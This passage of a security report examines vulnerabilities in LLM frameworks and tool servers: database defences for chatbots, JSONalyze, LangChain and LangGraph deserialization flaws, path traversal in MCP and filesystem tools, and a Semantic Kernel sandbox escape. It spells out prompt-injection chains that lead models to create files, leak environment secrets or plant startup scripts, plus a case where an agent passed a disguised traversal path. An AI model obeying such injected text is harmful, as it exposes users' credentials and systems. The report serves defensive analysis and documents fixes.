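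| Preloading | The application fetches the user's data beforehand and puts it in the prompt | Listing the users table, reading another user's data | 0.7 milliseconds on average, plus the cost of a longer prompt |
| LLM guard | A second model inspects the query results before the first model sees them | Both indirect attacks | 0.35 to 0.51 seconds per question |

With a restricted role, the application keeps two database connections, a read-only one for the chatbot and one with full rights for the rest of the website. Of the four defences, this adds the least overhead and is the only one that stopped direct attempts to change data. It does little for privacy, because an account that can read the users table can read every row in it. PostgreSQL can limit an account to certain columns, which would hide phone numbers, but this does not restrict which customers' rows the account can read.

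Query rewriting makes that distinction in the application's code. In the shop example, the parser would replace the orders table in the model's query with a subquery that selects only customer 42's rows. The result is the same as with row-level security, and the method also works on databases that lack it. However, the parser has to recognize every way a query can refer to the table, and a query it missed would return everyone's rows. Pedro and colleagues leave it to future work to ensure that their techniques are sound.

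Preloading would work well for customer 42. The application could fetch her 12 orders with a parameterized query and put them in the prompt, so the chatbot would need no access to the orders table. Preloading would not work for questions about two million reviews, because they would not fit in a prompt.

The guard was the only defence that stopped the planted posting from changing the chatbot's answer. The query in that attack was harmless and the user was allowed to see the rows, so database permissions would not have blocked it. But the guard is also a model that reads the attacker's text, and the researchers describe it as a partial mitigation. They included examples of possible attacks in its prompt and tested it on only two indirect attacks, so the result is weak evidence that it would catch unfamiliar ones. They did not measure how often it flags harmless reviews. The guard added about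 0.4 seconds on average, increasing the chatbot's response time by 8% to 20%.

The planted email change shows why row-level security needs a read-only role as well. The agent runs the update in the session of the user who asked the question. If the planted text targeted that user's own account, a policy that lets customers edit their own records would allow the change. Row-level security stops customers from reading or changing one another's records, but it does not check whether a customer wanted a change that the model makes on their behalf.

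### CVE-2024-12911: a temporary table with access to the disk

LlamaIndex's *JSONalyze Query Engine* answers questions about lists of records, such as the data an agent gets from a web service. It loads the list into a temporary table in SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside the application's process. The model writes an SQL query to answer the user's question, JSONalyze runs it, and the model puts the result into a sentence. In the documentation's example, the list contains 16 people, and the model's query computes their average age, 29.375.

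The table is an in-memory copy of the data, so a query that deleted every row would do no lasting harm. But a query that was supposed to read the table could still create files on the server's disk. SQLite's ATTACH command opens another database file by its path, using the application's permissions, and creates the file if it doesn't exist.

The vulnerability is CVE-2024-12911. Its official record, MITRE's *SQL Injection in run-llama/llama_index* (2025), describes an SQL injection through prompt injection that can lead to arbitrary file creation and denial of service. Its severity score is 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on availability and a low impact on data integrity. *CVE-2024-12911*, an analysis by the security company SentinelOne, explains that JSONalyze ran the model's SQL without checking the statement type. An attacker could also slow or stall the application with a query that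 used up its resources. SentinelOne names SQLite's writefile function as another way to create files, but that function belongs to SQLite's command-line program and is not in the ordinary library, so ATTACH is the more likely route.

Accounts of the fix differ. According to Ma and colleagues, the developers used SQLite's authorizer, a function that the application supplies and SQLite calls while preparing a statement, to allow or deny each action in it. The patch denied ATTACH and allowed ordinary reads. An automated repair tool searched for dangerous keywords instead, and it also blocked harmless queries (see the section on where the check belongs).

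LlamaIndex's own pages describe JSONalyze differently. The changelog for version 0.12.3, released on December 6, 2024, lists a fix that moved JSONalyze to a separate package for experimental features. Developers who try to use the old version now get an error message, reproduced in LlamaIndex's *JSONalyze query engine*, warning that the tool "allows for arbitrary file creation" and that they should use it in a secure environment. If the authorizer blocks ATTACH, that warning should be out of date. Perhaps the developers added the authorizer to the experimental package later and left the message unchanged. Anyone who uses JSONalyze should check whether their installed version has an authorizer, and treat the warning as accurate if it doesn't.

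The records also list different safe versions. MITRE gives 0.5.1, while OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1555* (2026) gives 0.12.3, which matches the changelog. MITRE's number may refer to the experimental package, which went from version 0.4.0 in October 2024 to 0.5.2 in mid-December. A developer using version 0.11 of the main package might compare it with 0.5.1 and wrongly conclude that the flaw was already fixed.

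### What the database can refuse

A read-only role prevents most changes, but a query that reads data can still call a function, and some functions change data using the rights of the person who created them. The developer therefore has to check which functions the role may call as well as which tables it may read. Some databases also offer a read-only mode for a session. This is weaker than a read-only role because a statement may be able to switch the mode off, but cannot give its own role new rights in the same way.

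A view is a stored query that behaves like a table. The shop could create a view of the orders table that leaves out delivery addresses and includes only the current customer's rows, and let the chatbot's role read the view but not the table. This also gives the model a simpler description of the database to work from. But views in PostgreSQL normally read the underlying table with the rights of the view's owner. If the owner is exempt from the table's row-level security, the view returns everyone's rows unless it contains its own condition. Since version 15, developers can make a view use the rights of the role running the query instead. Some queries can also reveal hidden rows through error messages. PostgreSQL's separate security barrier option stops the engine from running untrusted functions before the view's condition.

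An application can also check a query before sending it. Searching the text for words such as "drop" or "update" is unreliable, since a customer may be looking for drop earrings or the table may have a column called updated_at. A better check parses the text and accepts it only if it is a single read query that uses only approved tables and functions. This would have rejected the ATTACH command, and would reject an attempt to change the customer number used for row-level security. The check depends on the parser interpreting the text exactly as the database engine does, and SQL varies enough between products that a parser written for one may misread another. It also would not catch customer 42's faulty query, which is a single read from an approved table.

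An authorizer avoids the parsing problem because SQLite itself identifies the actions in the statement and reports them. The developer can deny everything except reading certain columns, and can make a column appear empty. But an authorizer works on tables, columns and types of action, so it cannot limit a query to customer 42's rows. SQLite also has no user accounts or row-level security. The developer can instead copy only the customer's rows into a temporary database and let the model query that, much as JSONalyze does with its list, and use an authorizer to deny ATTACH.

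None of these measures stops a query that is permitted but very slow. If the model joins the 10,000-row orders table to itself without a condition, the engine has to consider 100 million pairs of rows, and adding a third copy of the table raises that to a trillion combinations. LangChain's template asks the model to limit the number of rows it returns, but the model may ignore this. A row limit also doesn't help if the query only counts the combinations, because the engine does all that work to return one number. A time limit on each statement does stop such queries, but a PostgreSQL session can change its own time limit, so the application again has to reject statements that change settings. It also has to limit how many queries a user can start, since many queries that each finish within the time limit can still overload the database.

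## Deserialization of model output and stored agent state

Applications often save model output so that they can resume a conversation, show a log or reuse an answer. They serialize the output, converting it into text or bytes, and deserialize it when they need it again. Someone who influenced the output, or who can alter the saved copy, may be able to affect the application when it loads the data.

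### Reading data and rebuilding objects

JSON, the text format that most web services use to exchange data, can represent only strings, numbers, true and false, an empty value, lists, and dictionaries (sets of named values), so a program that parses JSON gets back only these plain values. A harmful command inside a string remains text unless another part of the program runs it.

Each object in a program belongs to a class, and the class has a constructor, a function that runs whenever the program creates an object of that class. A constructor can open a file or contact a server. A loader that rebuilds objects from saved data therefore runs code, and that data influences which code runs and with what arguments.

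Python's built-in pickle format is the extreme case, because pickled data can make the loader call almost any function. LangGraph used pickle in its cache as a fallback for values it couldn't save any other way. According to OSV's *GHSA-mhr3-j7m5-c7c9* (2026), an attacker who could write to the cache could run code in the application. Only developers who had turned caching on were affected, and the fallback has been off by default since version 4.0.0 of the langgraph-checkpoint package.

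JSON looks like a safe alternative, but a framework that wants to save its objects as JSON needs some way to label them. The usual solution is to reserve a key. In this invented example, the key `__type__` marks a date:

```json
{"name": "Alice", "joined": {"__type__": "date", "value": "2025-03-01"}}
```

The loader turns the inner dictionary into a date object and leaves the rest as plain data. If the profile also has a preferences field that can hold any dictionary, a user can submit one that contains `__type__`. After the program saves and reloads the profile, nothing distinguishes the user's dictionary from one the program wrote, so the loader tries to build an object from it.

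This is the O'Brien problem again, with a reserved key in place of the apostrophe. The program can solve it by escaping. When it saves a plain dictionary that contains the reserved key, it wraps the dictionary in a second marker so that the loader treats the contents as plain data. It has to do this for every such dictionary, at every level of nesting.

### CVE-2025-68664: the missing escape in LangChain

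LangChain's functions dumps() and dumpd() serialize objects, and load() and loads() rebuild them. The key "lc" is reserved for this serialization format. In December 2025, the security company Cyata (2025) reported that dumps() and dumpd() had failed to escape dictionaries containing "lc" for two and a half years. Its researcher, Yarden Porat, had been examining the loader and took some time to notice that the fault was in the serialization code.

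An attack through a model's reply goes as follows:

1. The attacker uses prompt injection to influence the reply, so that one of its structured fields contains a dictionary with the "lc" key. Two such fields are additional_kwargs, which holds extra data that came with the message, and response_metadata.
2. The application uses an ordinary LangChain feature, such as streaming a log of the model's work, that passes the reply to a dump function. The function copies the attacker's dictionary without escaping it.
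3. A load function reads the result, finds the marker and treats the dictionary as a saved LangChain object.
4. Depending on the type the dictionary declares, the loader either looks up a secret or creates an object with the arguments supplied.

The secret type lets developers save a model's configuration without writing its password or API key into the file. The saved version contains only the credential's name, and the loader fetches the value from the server's environment variables, where applications commonly keep credentials. Before the fix, the loader did this by default, so a dictionary could name any environment variable and the loader would replace the dictionary with that variable's value.

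The attacker still has to get the value out. If the application puts the rebuilt data into the conversation history, the model may reveal the value in a reply. Cyata also found a route for an attacker who never sees a reply. The constructor of LangChain's class for connecting to models on Amazon's Bedrock service sent a web request as soon as the loader created the object. The saved data could set both the request's destination and which environment variable it included.

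The loader already had an allowlist of classes, but the Bedrock class was on it. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, lists three LangChain packages that the allowlist covered, and the Amazon package is not among them. Cyata's list includes the Amazon package and several others, and is probably right, since Cyata's attack depended on the Bedrock class.

### Twelve ways to reach the loader

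Cyata counts 12 vulnerable flows in the maintainers' advisory. They include the streaming functions astream_log() and version 1 of astream_events(), message history, certain caches, document stores, loading shared prompts from LangChain's online Hub, and direct calls to the dump and load functions. Version 2 of astream_events() is not vulnerable.

The 12 flows cover two situations. In streaming and message history, the application serializes the data and loads it back itself, so correct escaping would stop the attack. A prompt from the Hub arrives already serialized, so its author can include the marker deliberately, and escaping in the dump functions makes no difference. Safety then depends on which objects the loader is allowed to build.

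The maintainers describe model response fields as the most common route of attack, and Cyata states that a single text prompt can trigger the flaw. There is less published evidence for this route than for the flaw itself. The advisory's example puts the dictionary directly into the program without a model, and Cyata withheld its full exploit to give developers time to update. Neither the maintainers nor Cyata reports how often a model would produce the required structure. If an application accepts the dictionary directly from a user, for instance in a metadata field, the attacker doesn't need the model.

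### The fix and the two scores

LangChain patched its core package, langchain-core, in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. The dump functions now escape dictionaries that contain the marker. By default, the load functions now rebuild only classes on an allowlist, do not fetch secrets from the environment, and reject templates written in Jinja2, a template language that can run Python code.

The advisory is unclear about which classes the default allowlist admits. One passage says it admits only classes in LangChain's core package, but another says that classes for connecting to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models will load without changes. Developers can avoid relying on either statement by listing the classes they need, as the maintainers recommend.

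GitHub, which issued the CVE number, scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) scored it 8.2, according to Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025). The assessments differ only on scope, the CVSS metric for whether an attack can harm systems beyond the vulnerable component. Only GitHub judged that it can. Stolen API keys give access to other services, which supports GitHub's view. Both assessments rate the loss of confidentiality as high, the effect on integrity as low and the effect on availability as none.

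Those ratings fit stolen secrets better than remote code execution, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-68664* uses the same ratings as GitHub and describes the flaw as allowing attackers to run arbitrary code. Cyata claims only that the loader could create a Jinja2 prompt template from the attacker's data, and that code in the template would run if the application later filled it in. Cyata suspected that the loader alone might be enough to run code, but had not found a way to do it.

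LangChain's JavaScript library had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

The Python version of LangChain was still vulnerable after the December patch, and its maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-44843 in May 2026. According to OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), some older parts of LangChain, including message history and the two streaming functions, could still call the loader with a setting that allowed every class on LangChain's full list. Porat had also found a way around the new escaping, through the code that recognizes saved secrets. Versions 1.3.3 and 0.3.85 contain the fixes.

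The May advisory describes another harm, in which an attacker could make the loader create chat messages that appear to come from the model or the developer. LangChain could store these messages in the conversation history, and the model would then read them in later prompts. Here a deserialization flaw leads to prompt injection, the reverse of the December attack.

### LangGraph: from a history search to code execution

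LangGraph saves a checkpoint after each step an agent takes, so the agent can resume later. Developers choose where to store the checkpoints. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), published by the security company Check Point, describes an attack on an agent that stores its checkpoints in SQLite.

Each row of the checkpoint table holds the serialized state, a label for its format, and metadata such as the user's ID and the step number. An application can let users search their checkpoints with LangGraph's get_state_history() function, which accepts a filter made of field names and values. A search for user_id equal to "alice" should return only Alice's checkpoints.

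LangGraph sent the value "alice" to the database as a parameter but pasted the field name into the text of the query. Whoever chose the field name could add SQL to the query (CVE-2025-67644). Unlike the column names in the section on SQL injection, this name was part of a text argument to an SQLite function, so a placeholder would have worked for it too.

By itself, the injection could return every user's checkpoints. Porat combined it with a second flaw to run code:

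1. The attacker sends a history search whose field name contains a second query.
2. SQL can combine the results of two queries, so the database returns an extra row that exists nowhere in the table. The attacker has written all of its contents, including the serialized state.
3. LangGraph processes the returned rows and deserializes the state in each one, using the format that the row's label names.
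4. The attacker labels the row as MessagePack, or msgpack, a compact binary format similar to JSON. Developers can add their own types to msgpack, and LangGraph had added one for rebuilding Python objects. Its data contains the name of a Python module, the name of something in that module, and an argument.
5. The loader imports the module and calls whatever the data named, with that argument. Because it did not check the names, the data could select a function that runs operating-system commands.

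According to Check Point, an attacker on such a server could reach the keys for the model provider, customer data, past conversations and the internal network.

The msgpack step matters because LangGraph had already disabled pickle by default for checkpoints. A data format such as msgpack doesn't help much if the developer adds a type that can call any function.

### Which number belongs to the loader

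The loader flaw in this chain is CVE-2026-28277, though some secondary accounts list it as CVE-2025-64439. Porat's report uses CVE-2026-28277 for the msgpack flaw, except in one line of the timeline that misprints it as CVE-2026-28227. The GitHub advisory in GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) gives the same number for unsafe msgpack loading.

CVE-2025-64439 is an earlier flaw in the same serializer, which explains the confusion. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) describes how it worked. LangGraph normally saved checkpoints as msgpack but fell back to JSON when text contained certain invalid Unicode characters. The JSON loader recognized a marker, again using the "lc" key, that could name any Python function to call. The maintainers' demonstration saved a dictionary containing a harmful marker during one request to an agent and ran the function it named during the next. An attacker without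 database access could exploit the flaw by getting the dictionary into the agent's state and triggering the fallback.

The maintainers published that advisory on November 5, 2025, with a fix in langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0. Porat reported the flaws in his chain on November 19. He wrote that by then the JSON route did not lead to code execution. In July 2026, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) recorded another JSON flaw in checkpoint loading, which GitLab lists as CVE-2026-48775. It affected versions before 4.1.1 and might let someone who could alter stored checkpoints execute code. Porat's statement about JSON may therefore have been too broad, although the maintainers know of no practical attack using the later flaw.

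### What the attack requires

An application was vulnerable to the full chain only if its developer self-hosted LangGraph, stored checkpoints in SQLite, and let users control the names of the filter fields in a history search. LangChain's managed hosting service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable.

A similar flaw, CVE-2026-27022, affected checkpoints stored in Redis, an in-memory database. It also requires that the developer host LangGraph and let users control the filter. Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that the chain could be exploited with either SQLite or Redis. But GCVE's *GHSA-5MX2-W598-339M* (2026) describes a flaw in the JavaScript version of LangGraph that let an attacker read other users' conversations. It gives no route to code execution, and Porat's report builds its code-execution chain on SQLite. The Redis flaw is fixed in version 1.0.2, so The Hacker News is wrong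 to list only versions before 1.0.1 as affected.

The maintainers and Porat assess the danger differently. In their advisory on the SQL injection, OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), the maintainers suggest that users who can choose filter fields probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. This seems doubtful for a public service where each customer should see only their own history, and the maintainers concede in the same advisory that the injection bypasses such restrictions.

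The maintainers' advisory on the loader states that an attacker must be able to change stored checkpoints, which usually means a serious break-in has already happened. Porat's chain didn't change stored checkpoints, because the harmful bytes existed only in a query result. The maintainers had fixed the SQL injection by the time the advisory appeared in March 2026, so their statement that they knew of no practical attack was reasonable for updated installations.

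The SQL injection scores 7.3 and the loader 6.8, both below the critical band, but these scores understate the severity of the two flaws combined. CVSS rates one flaw at a time, and the loader's score is based on the attacker already having high privileges, a requirement that the SQL injection removed.

### Where the model takes part

In the LangGraph chain, the attacker sends a web request to the history search, and no model has to process anything. A model would be involved only if the developer let it write the filter, perhaps through a tool that searches past conversations, and prompt injection could then produce the harmful field name. In its ordinary form, the chain is therefore an LLM-ecosystem vulnerability under the LLM-in-the-loop test.

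| Vulnerability | What the attacker has to influence | The model's part | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68664, LangChain's marker key | A dictionary that the application saves and reloads, or serialized data from outside | Its reply can carry the dictionary, but user input can too | langchain-core 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
| CVE-2026-44843, LangChain's broad class lists | Structured input that LangChain keeps in its records of a run | None needed, though planted messages may steer it later | langchain-core 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 |
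| CVE-2025-64439, LangGraph's JSON loader | Data in the agent's saved state | Its reply could carry the data if the agent saves it in structured form | langgraph-checkpoint 3.0.0 |
| CVE-2025-67644, SQLite history search | The name of a filter field | None, unless it writes the filter | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 |
| CVE-2026-28277, LangGraph's msgpack loader | The bytes of a checkpoint, in the store or in a query result | None, unless it helps deliver the bytes | langgraph 1.0.10, but only with the strict setting |
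| CVE-2026-27022, Redis history search | The name or value of a filter field | None, unless it writes the filter | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 |

### Safer loading

The simplest defence is to avoid deserializing objects directly from a model's reply. If a travel application needs a city and a date, it can parse the reply as JSON, check that it contains those two fields with the right types, and create its own objects from them, so that nothing in the reply determines which class is instantiated. Some tool-call parsers evaluate the model's text as code instead of parsing it, which removes this protection (see the section on dynamic evaluation).

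The same approach works for user input. LangChain's maintainers consider an application unlikely to be exposed to CVE-2026-44843 if it reduces each request to a plain string, or checks it against a fixed schema, before passing it to LangChain. The schema has to be specific, because a field that accepts any dictionary also accepts one with a marker key.

Some applications need to rebuild objects because an agent's state can include dates, messages and the developer's own classes. Their loaders should accept only a short allowlist of types. LangChain's allowlist excluded arbitrary Python functions but included a class that contacted a server when created, so developers need to check each class's constructor as well as its name before allowing it.

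LangGraph's fix for the msgpack loader added a list of allowed types, but by default the loader in version 1.0.10 still rebuilds any type and logs a warning if the type is not registered. It refuses types only if a developer sets the environment variable LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK or passes a list explicitly. In strict mode, it accepts a built-in set of simple types, such as dates and decimal numbers, and LangGraph can add the types declared in the agent's design. Some storage components don't support the list, and with those LangGraph may skip the check and log a warning. A developer's custom loading function can also bypass the check.

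Signing protects stored state from tampering. The application computes a short code from the saved bytes and a secret key, stores the code beside them, and recomputes it before deserializing to check that the two match. An attacker who can write to the database but doesn't have the key cannot produce a matching code. This would have stopped Porat's chain at the third step, provided the loader rejected unsigned data, because the forged row would have had no valid code. The code should also cover the conversation's ID, or an attacker could copy one customer's validly signed checkpoint into another's history.

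Signing does not protect against the flaw in LangChain's dump functions, because the application itself saved the attacker's dictionary and would have signed it too. A valid signature shows that the data hasn't changed since the application saved it, but doesn't show where the contents came from. LangGraph's maintainers recommend restricting who can write to the checkpoint store and changing credentials after a suspected break-in, but these measures also don't help when the application itself saves the attacker's data.

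Keeping secrets away from the loader reduces the damage if the other checks fail. LangChain no longer loads secrets from environment variables by default, and its maintainers advise turning this back on only for trusted data. The restriction does not help once an attacker can run code in the application, because that code can read the environment variables directly. Developers can limit what an attacker could steal by giving the process only the credentials it needs. An agent that summarizes support tickets needs a key for its model provider, but probably not the password for the billing system.

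## File paths chosen by the model

An agent that summarizes support tickets may also have to open the attachments. Suppose the application stores them in /srv/files and gives the model a tool that reads a file by name. When the model passes the name 118/letter.txt, the tool joins it to the directory and opens /srv/files/118/letter.txt. Joining the strings does not ensure that every path stays inside /srv/files, although the developer expects it to.

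### From a name to a file

An operating system resolves a path one component at a time, where a component is the text between two slashes. A path can lead out of a directory through the component `..`, which moves up one directory, or through a symbolic link, which redirects the system to another path.

If the model supplies the name ../keys/mail.txt, the ".." takes the system from /srv/files up to /srv, and it then opens /srv/keys/mail.txt, which holds the mail server's password. Python's path-joining functions also discard the base directory if the name starts with a slash, so the model could supply /srv/keys/mail.txt directly.

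A developer might remove the dot segments from the joined path and then test whether the result starts with "/srv/files". This rejects the password file but admits /srv/files-old, a neighboring directory of deleted customers' attachments, because its path starts with the same ten characters. Adding a slash to the end of the prefix fixes this but doesn't protect against symbolic links. For example, a customer might upload an archive containing a symbolic link called "latest" that points to /srv/keys, and the program that unpacks the archive might recreate the link.

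| Name from the model | File that opens | Prefix test on the tidied path | Component test on the resolved path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118/letter.txt | /srv/files/118/letter.txt | Allows | Allows |
| ../keys/mail.txt | /srv/keys/mail.txt | Rejects | Rejects |
| ../files-old/staff.txt | /srv/files-old/staff.txt | Allows | Rejects |
| latest/mail.txt | /srv/keys/mail.txt | Allows | Rejects |

Simplifying a path as text can also give a different result from resolving it through the operating system. If /srv/files/latest is a link to /srv/keys, a text function given /srv/files/latest/../staff.txt cancels "latest" against the ".." and returns /srv/files/staff.txt. The operating system follows the link to /srv/keys, goes up one directory, and opens /srv/staff.txt.

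### Resolve, compare, open

The check has to use the path the system would really reach. In Python, the resolve function follows links and removes dots, and is_relative_to compares whole components, so "files-old" does not match "files":

```python
base = Path("/srv/files").resolve()
target = (base / name).resolve()
if not target.is_relative_to(base):
    raise PermissionError("outside the permitted directory")
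```

*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a study of servers that offer tools to models, points out that a confinement check works only if it runs after all changes to the path. If the program decodes or expands the name afterwards, it opens a different path from the one it checked.

The program should then open the resolved path, which no longer contains any links, and refuse to follow any link it finds there. Otherwise, someone who can change the directory could replace a folder with a link after the program checks the path but before it opens the file. The common "no follow" option covers only the last component of the path. On Linux, the newer openat2 system call can refuse links anywhere in the path, or refuse to leave a given directory, while it opens the file.

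Confining paths to a base directory protects only the files outside it. If /srv/files holds every customer's attachments, a model working on one customer's ticket can still read another's. The application should set the base directory from the login, for example /srv/files/42 for customer 42. Often the model does not need to supply a path, because the application can give it a numbered list of the ticket's attachments, let it pick one, and look up the path itself.

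*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), lists unresolved links among the common mistakes, along with giving a tool access to a whole home directory when it needs one subfolder. Such broad access makes even a perfect path check nearly useless.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's filesystem server

Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, a reference implementation meant as an example for other developers, lets a model read, write and list files inside directories that the user names at startup. Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate found that it contained both the prefix mistake and a mistake in how it handled links.

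CVE-2025-53110 is the prefix mistake. The server normalized the requested path and checked whether it started with the text of an allowed directory. Beber, in *EscapeRoute*, set the allowed directory to /private/tmp/allow_dir and asked Claude to list /private/tmp/allow_dir_sensitive_credentials. The server allowed it, and writing worked too. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) confirms that the flaw occurs when an allowed directory's name matches the start of another path, and scores it 7.3 out of 10.

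CVE-2025-53109 is subtler because the server did resolve links, and it raised an error when a link's target lay outside the allowed directories. But the function that resolves links fails on files that do not exist yet, so the error handler checked the parent directory instead. It did this for every error, including the one raised for a forbidden target. The directory containing the link passed the check, and the server returned the original path with the link still in it. The handler should have checked the parent directory only when the error was a missing file.

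In Beber's demonstration, the link was created by a user with few rights on the same computer, not by the model. The user put it in a directory that passed the prefix test, pointed it at a protected system file, and then asked Claude, which was running on behalf of a more privileged user, to read it. This is a classic confused deputy attack, and it assumes the attacker already has an account on the machine. The prefix flaw can be exploited without an account, as long as there is a neighboring directory with a suitable name.

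Claude noted in its reply that it had reached a directory outside its permitted list and that a security vulnerability might be the cause. The server had already allowed the access by then.

Beber reported both flaws on March 30, 2025, and Anthropic released the fix on July 1. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and GCVE's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) both list 2025.7.1 as a safe version, but for the older-style number GitLab gives 0.6.3 and GCVE gives 0.6.4. GCVE files the link flaw under CWE-59, link following, so a count of path flaws that searches only for CWE-22 will miss it. According to *My Credentials, Please* (2026), a study of file access in MCP servers, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has had both a prefix bypass and a link-following flaw.

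### Reading, writing and overwriting

When the model reads a file, the contents go into its next prompt, so they can leak just as extra rows from a query can, even if they don't appear in the final answer.

Writing a new file does not expose anything by itself, but it can fill a disk or plant a file for another program to find. A developer can request that the operating system create a file only if the name is free. On Unix systems, the request also fails if the name is a symbolic link, whatever the link points to.

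Overwriting can do damage without any path traversal. If the model saves its summary as letter.txt, it destroys the customer's letter, and the confinement check allows the write because the file is inside the permitted directory. The application can make the attachments read-only, give the model a separate directory for its own files, and keep earlier versions of anything the model may replace.

Writing a file becomes remote code execution when a program later loads or runs it. Beber demonstrated this with Launch Agents, settings files that list programs macOS starts when a user logs in. He made a link to a settings file in the Launch Agents folder, had Claude write the file's contents through the link, and logged in again, which opened the Calculator. He names scheduled tasks and system libraries as other possible targets. A web application may load templates or program modules from its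 own folder, and the checkpoint loaders described in the previous section rebuild objects from whatever bytes a file contains. A permitted directory should therefore contain nothing that another program loads automatically. The same applies to other ways of creating a file, including the ATTACH command in a model-written SQL query.

A coding agent, which writes files for someone to run, has to rely on isolation and review instead.

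### CVE-2026-25592: a download out of the sandbox

Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework, has a plugin that runs model-written Python in an isolated sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, with its own file system. Two helper functions run on the computer that hosts the agent and copy files into and out of the sandbox.

Microsoft (2026) reported that its developers had accidentally marked the download function in the .NET version as a tool for the model. One of the function's arguments was the path on the host where it would save the file. The developers had meant their own code to supply this path, so the function accepted any value, and an attack did not require `../` sequences or symbolic links.

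The attack takes three steps:

1. Injected text leads the model to run code that creates a harmful script inside the sandbox, where it can do no damage to the host.
2. The text then leads the model to call the download function, with the Windows Startup folder as the destination.
3. Windows runs the script the next time the user signs in.

This route suits an agent on someone's own Windows computer. On a server where people rarely sign in, an attacker would instead need a file that the server loads regularly.

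The upload function in both the Python and .NET versions accepted any path on the host, so injected text could make the model copy a private key or password file into the sandbox.

Microsoft fixed the download flaw in version 1.71.0 by removing the mark that offered the function to the model, which is enough to stop the attack. For programs that call the function directly, it also added a check that resolves the path and compares it with a list of permitted directories. Developers have to turn on similar protection for uploads. For those who cannot update, NVD's *CVE-2026-25592* suggests a filter that checks the path in every call to either function.

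### CVE-2026-34070: does model output reach LangChain's prompt loader?

A LangChain prompt configuration can include a template and worked examples directly or give the paths of files that contain them. Corgea's *LangChain Core has Path Traversal vulnerabilites in legacy `load_prompt` functions*, which reproduces the maintainers' advisory, explains that the loader opened these paths without checking for a leading slash or parent-directory references (`..`).

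The loader reads only .txt files for templates and .json or .yaml files for examples. This restriction is weak because many programs keep credentials in those formats. The advisory's list includes Docker's settings file and Azure access tokens.

In both published accounts, a person supplies the path, and neither mentions a model choosing it. The advisory describes applications that accept prompt configurations from untrusted sources, such as tools for building AI applications with little code. In *LangDrained*, Tokarev (2026), who was among those who reported the flaw, describes a hypothetical platform where users share templates. An attacker shares a useful-looking template whose examples field names a server file, and LangChain reads that file whenever someone loads the template.

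Model output could reach the loader if an agent wrote or revised its own prompt configurations and the application then loaded them. This is plausible, but there is no published case of it, so CVE-2026-34070 belongs with the LLM-ecosystem vulnerabilities.

The model is more likely to matter after LangChain has loaded the file. Tokarev writes that the attacker has the credentials at that point, but loading only puts the file's contents into a prompt on the server. The attacker still has to see that prompt or get the model to repeat it.

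The maintainers call the functions undocumented legacy functions, while Tokarev calls the two main ones public and documented. He gives a severity score of 7.5. Version 1.2.22 of langchain-core rejects absolute paths and paths that use `..` to reach a parent directory unless the developer explicitly allows them. The maintainers plan to remove the functions in version 2.0.0.

### Path flaws in MCP servers

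In Ma and colleagues' dataset, path traversal was prominent only among the vulnerabilities that did not need the model. The vulnerabilities that did need it fall into five categories, none of which is about file paths. Any file path case among them would be one of the seven that involve an agent's choice of tool or arguments.

One likely reason is that LLM software does a lot of file handling that doesn't involve a model's replies. Web interfaces accept uploads, fetch model files and load saved prompts, and an attacker can put a crafted file name directly in the request. Early applications built on these frameworks mostly passed model output to databases and code evaluators. Model output could rarely cause path traversal until developers gave models tools that take file paths.

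MCP servers have given models many such tools, and the flaws recorded in them look different. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 disclosed vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Nine were path traversal, the second most common type after command injection, with 27. Forty took effect when a model called a tool. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found 24 vulnerabilities and also lists path traversal among the main types. Both collections date from February 2026 and probably overlap, so they are not independent evidence.

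Sun and colleagues scanned 39,884 server repositories and confirmed 106 previously unknown flaws. Of the 66 entries in their published CVE list, 23 are path traversal and one combines path traversal with a forged web request. The share is inflated because the scanner looked for only three types of flaw. But the researchers counted a flaw only after an agent had carried the harmful value to the vulnerable operation (a later section describes the method). The 23 path traversal entries are more than half as many as the 41 in Ma and colleagues' whole LLM-in-the-loop group.

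The tests support the idea that file tools are changing the situation, but they show only that a model can deliver the path, not that an attacker needs a model. If a server runs on the user's own computer and takes calls only from the user's agent, an outsider can attack it only through the model. An outsider may not need the model to attack a server on the public internet. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports tests of 414 internet-facing servers, 91.8% of which lacked OAuth, a standard way to control access. The 68 reportable flaws included path traversal through a cursor, the marker a program sends back to request the next page of results.

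Many of the arguments involved, such as cursors, do not look like file paths. Shi and colleagues classed only 6.1% of 1,856 MCP tools as file access, but the servers on Sun and colleagues' list include tools for Word documents, PDFs, email and MATLAB. *My Credentials, Please* describes ordinary Git version-control operations that exposed the host's credentials. That study confirmed 150 vulnerable instances, but the researchers inferred what each tool should be able to reach, so the total depends partly on their judgment.

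In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, lanhu_say, a tool for managing project messages, extracts a project number from a web address and uses it in a file path without checking that it is a number. When the researchers put parent-directory steps in place of the number, the agent replaced them with an ordinary number. When they hid the steps inside a well-formed address and presented the request as troubleshooting, the agent passed the address on unchanged and displayed the file's contents in its reply. The model's tendency to correct odd-looking values had blocked the first attempt by accident. If the tool had accepted only digits as a project number, it would have stopped both attempts.

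## Model output run as code, expressions or templates

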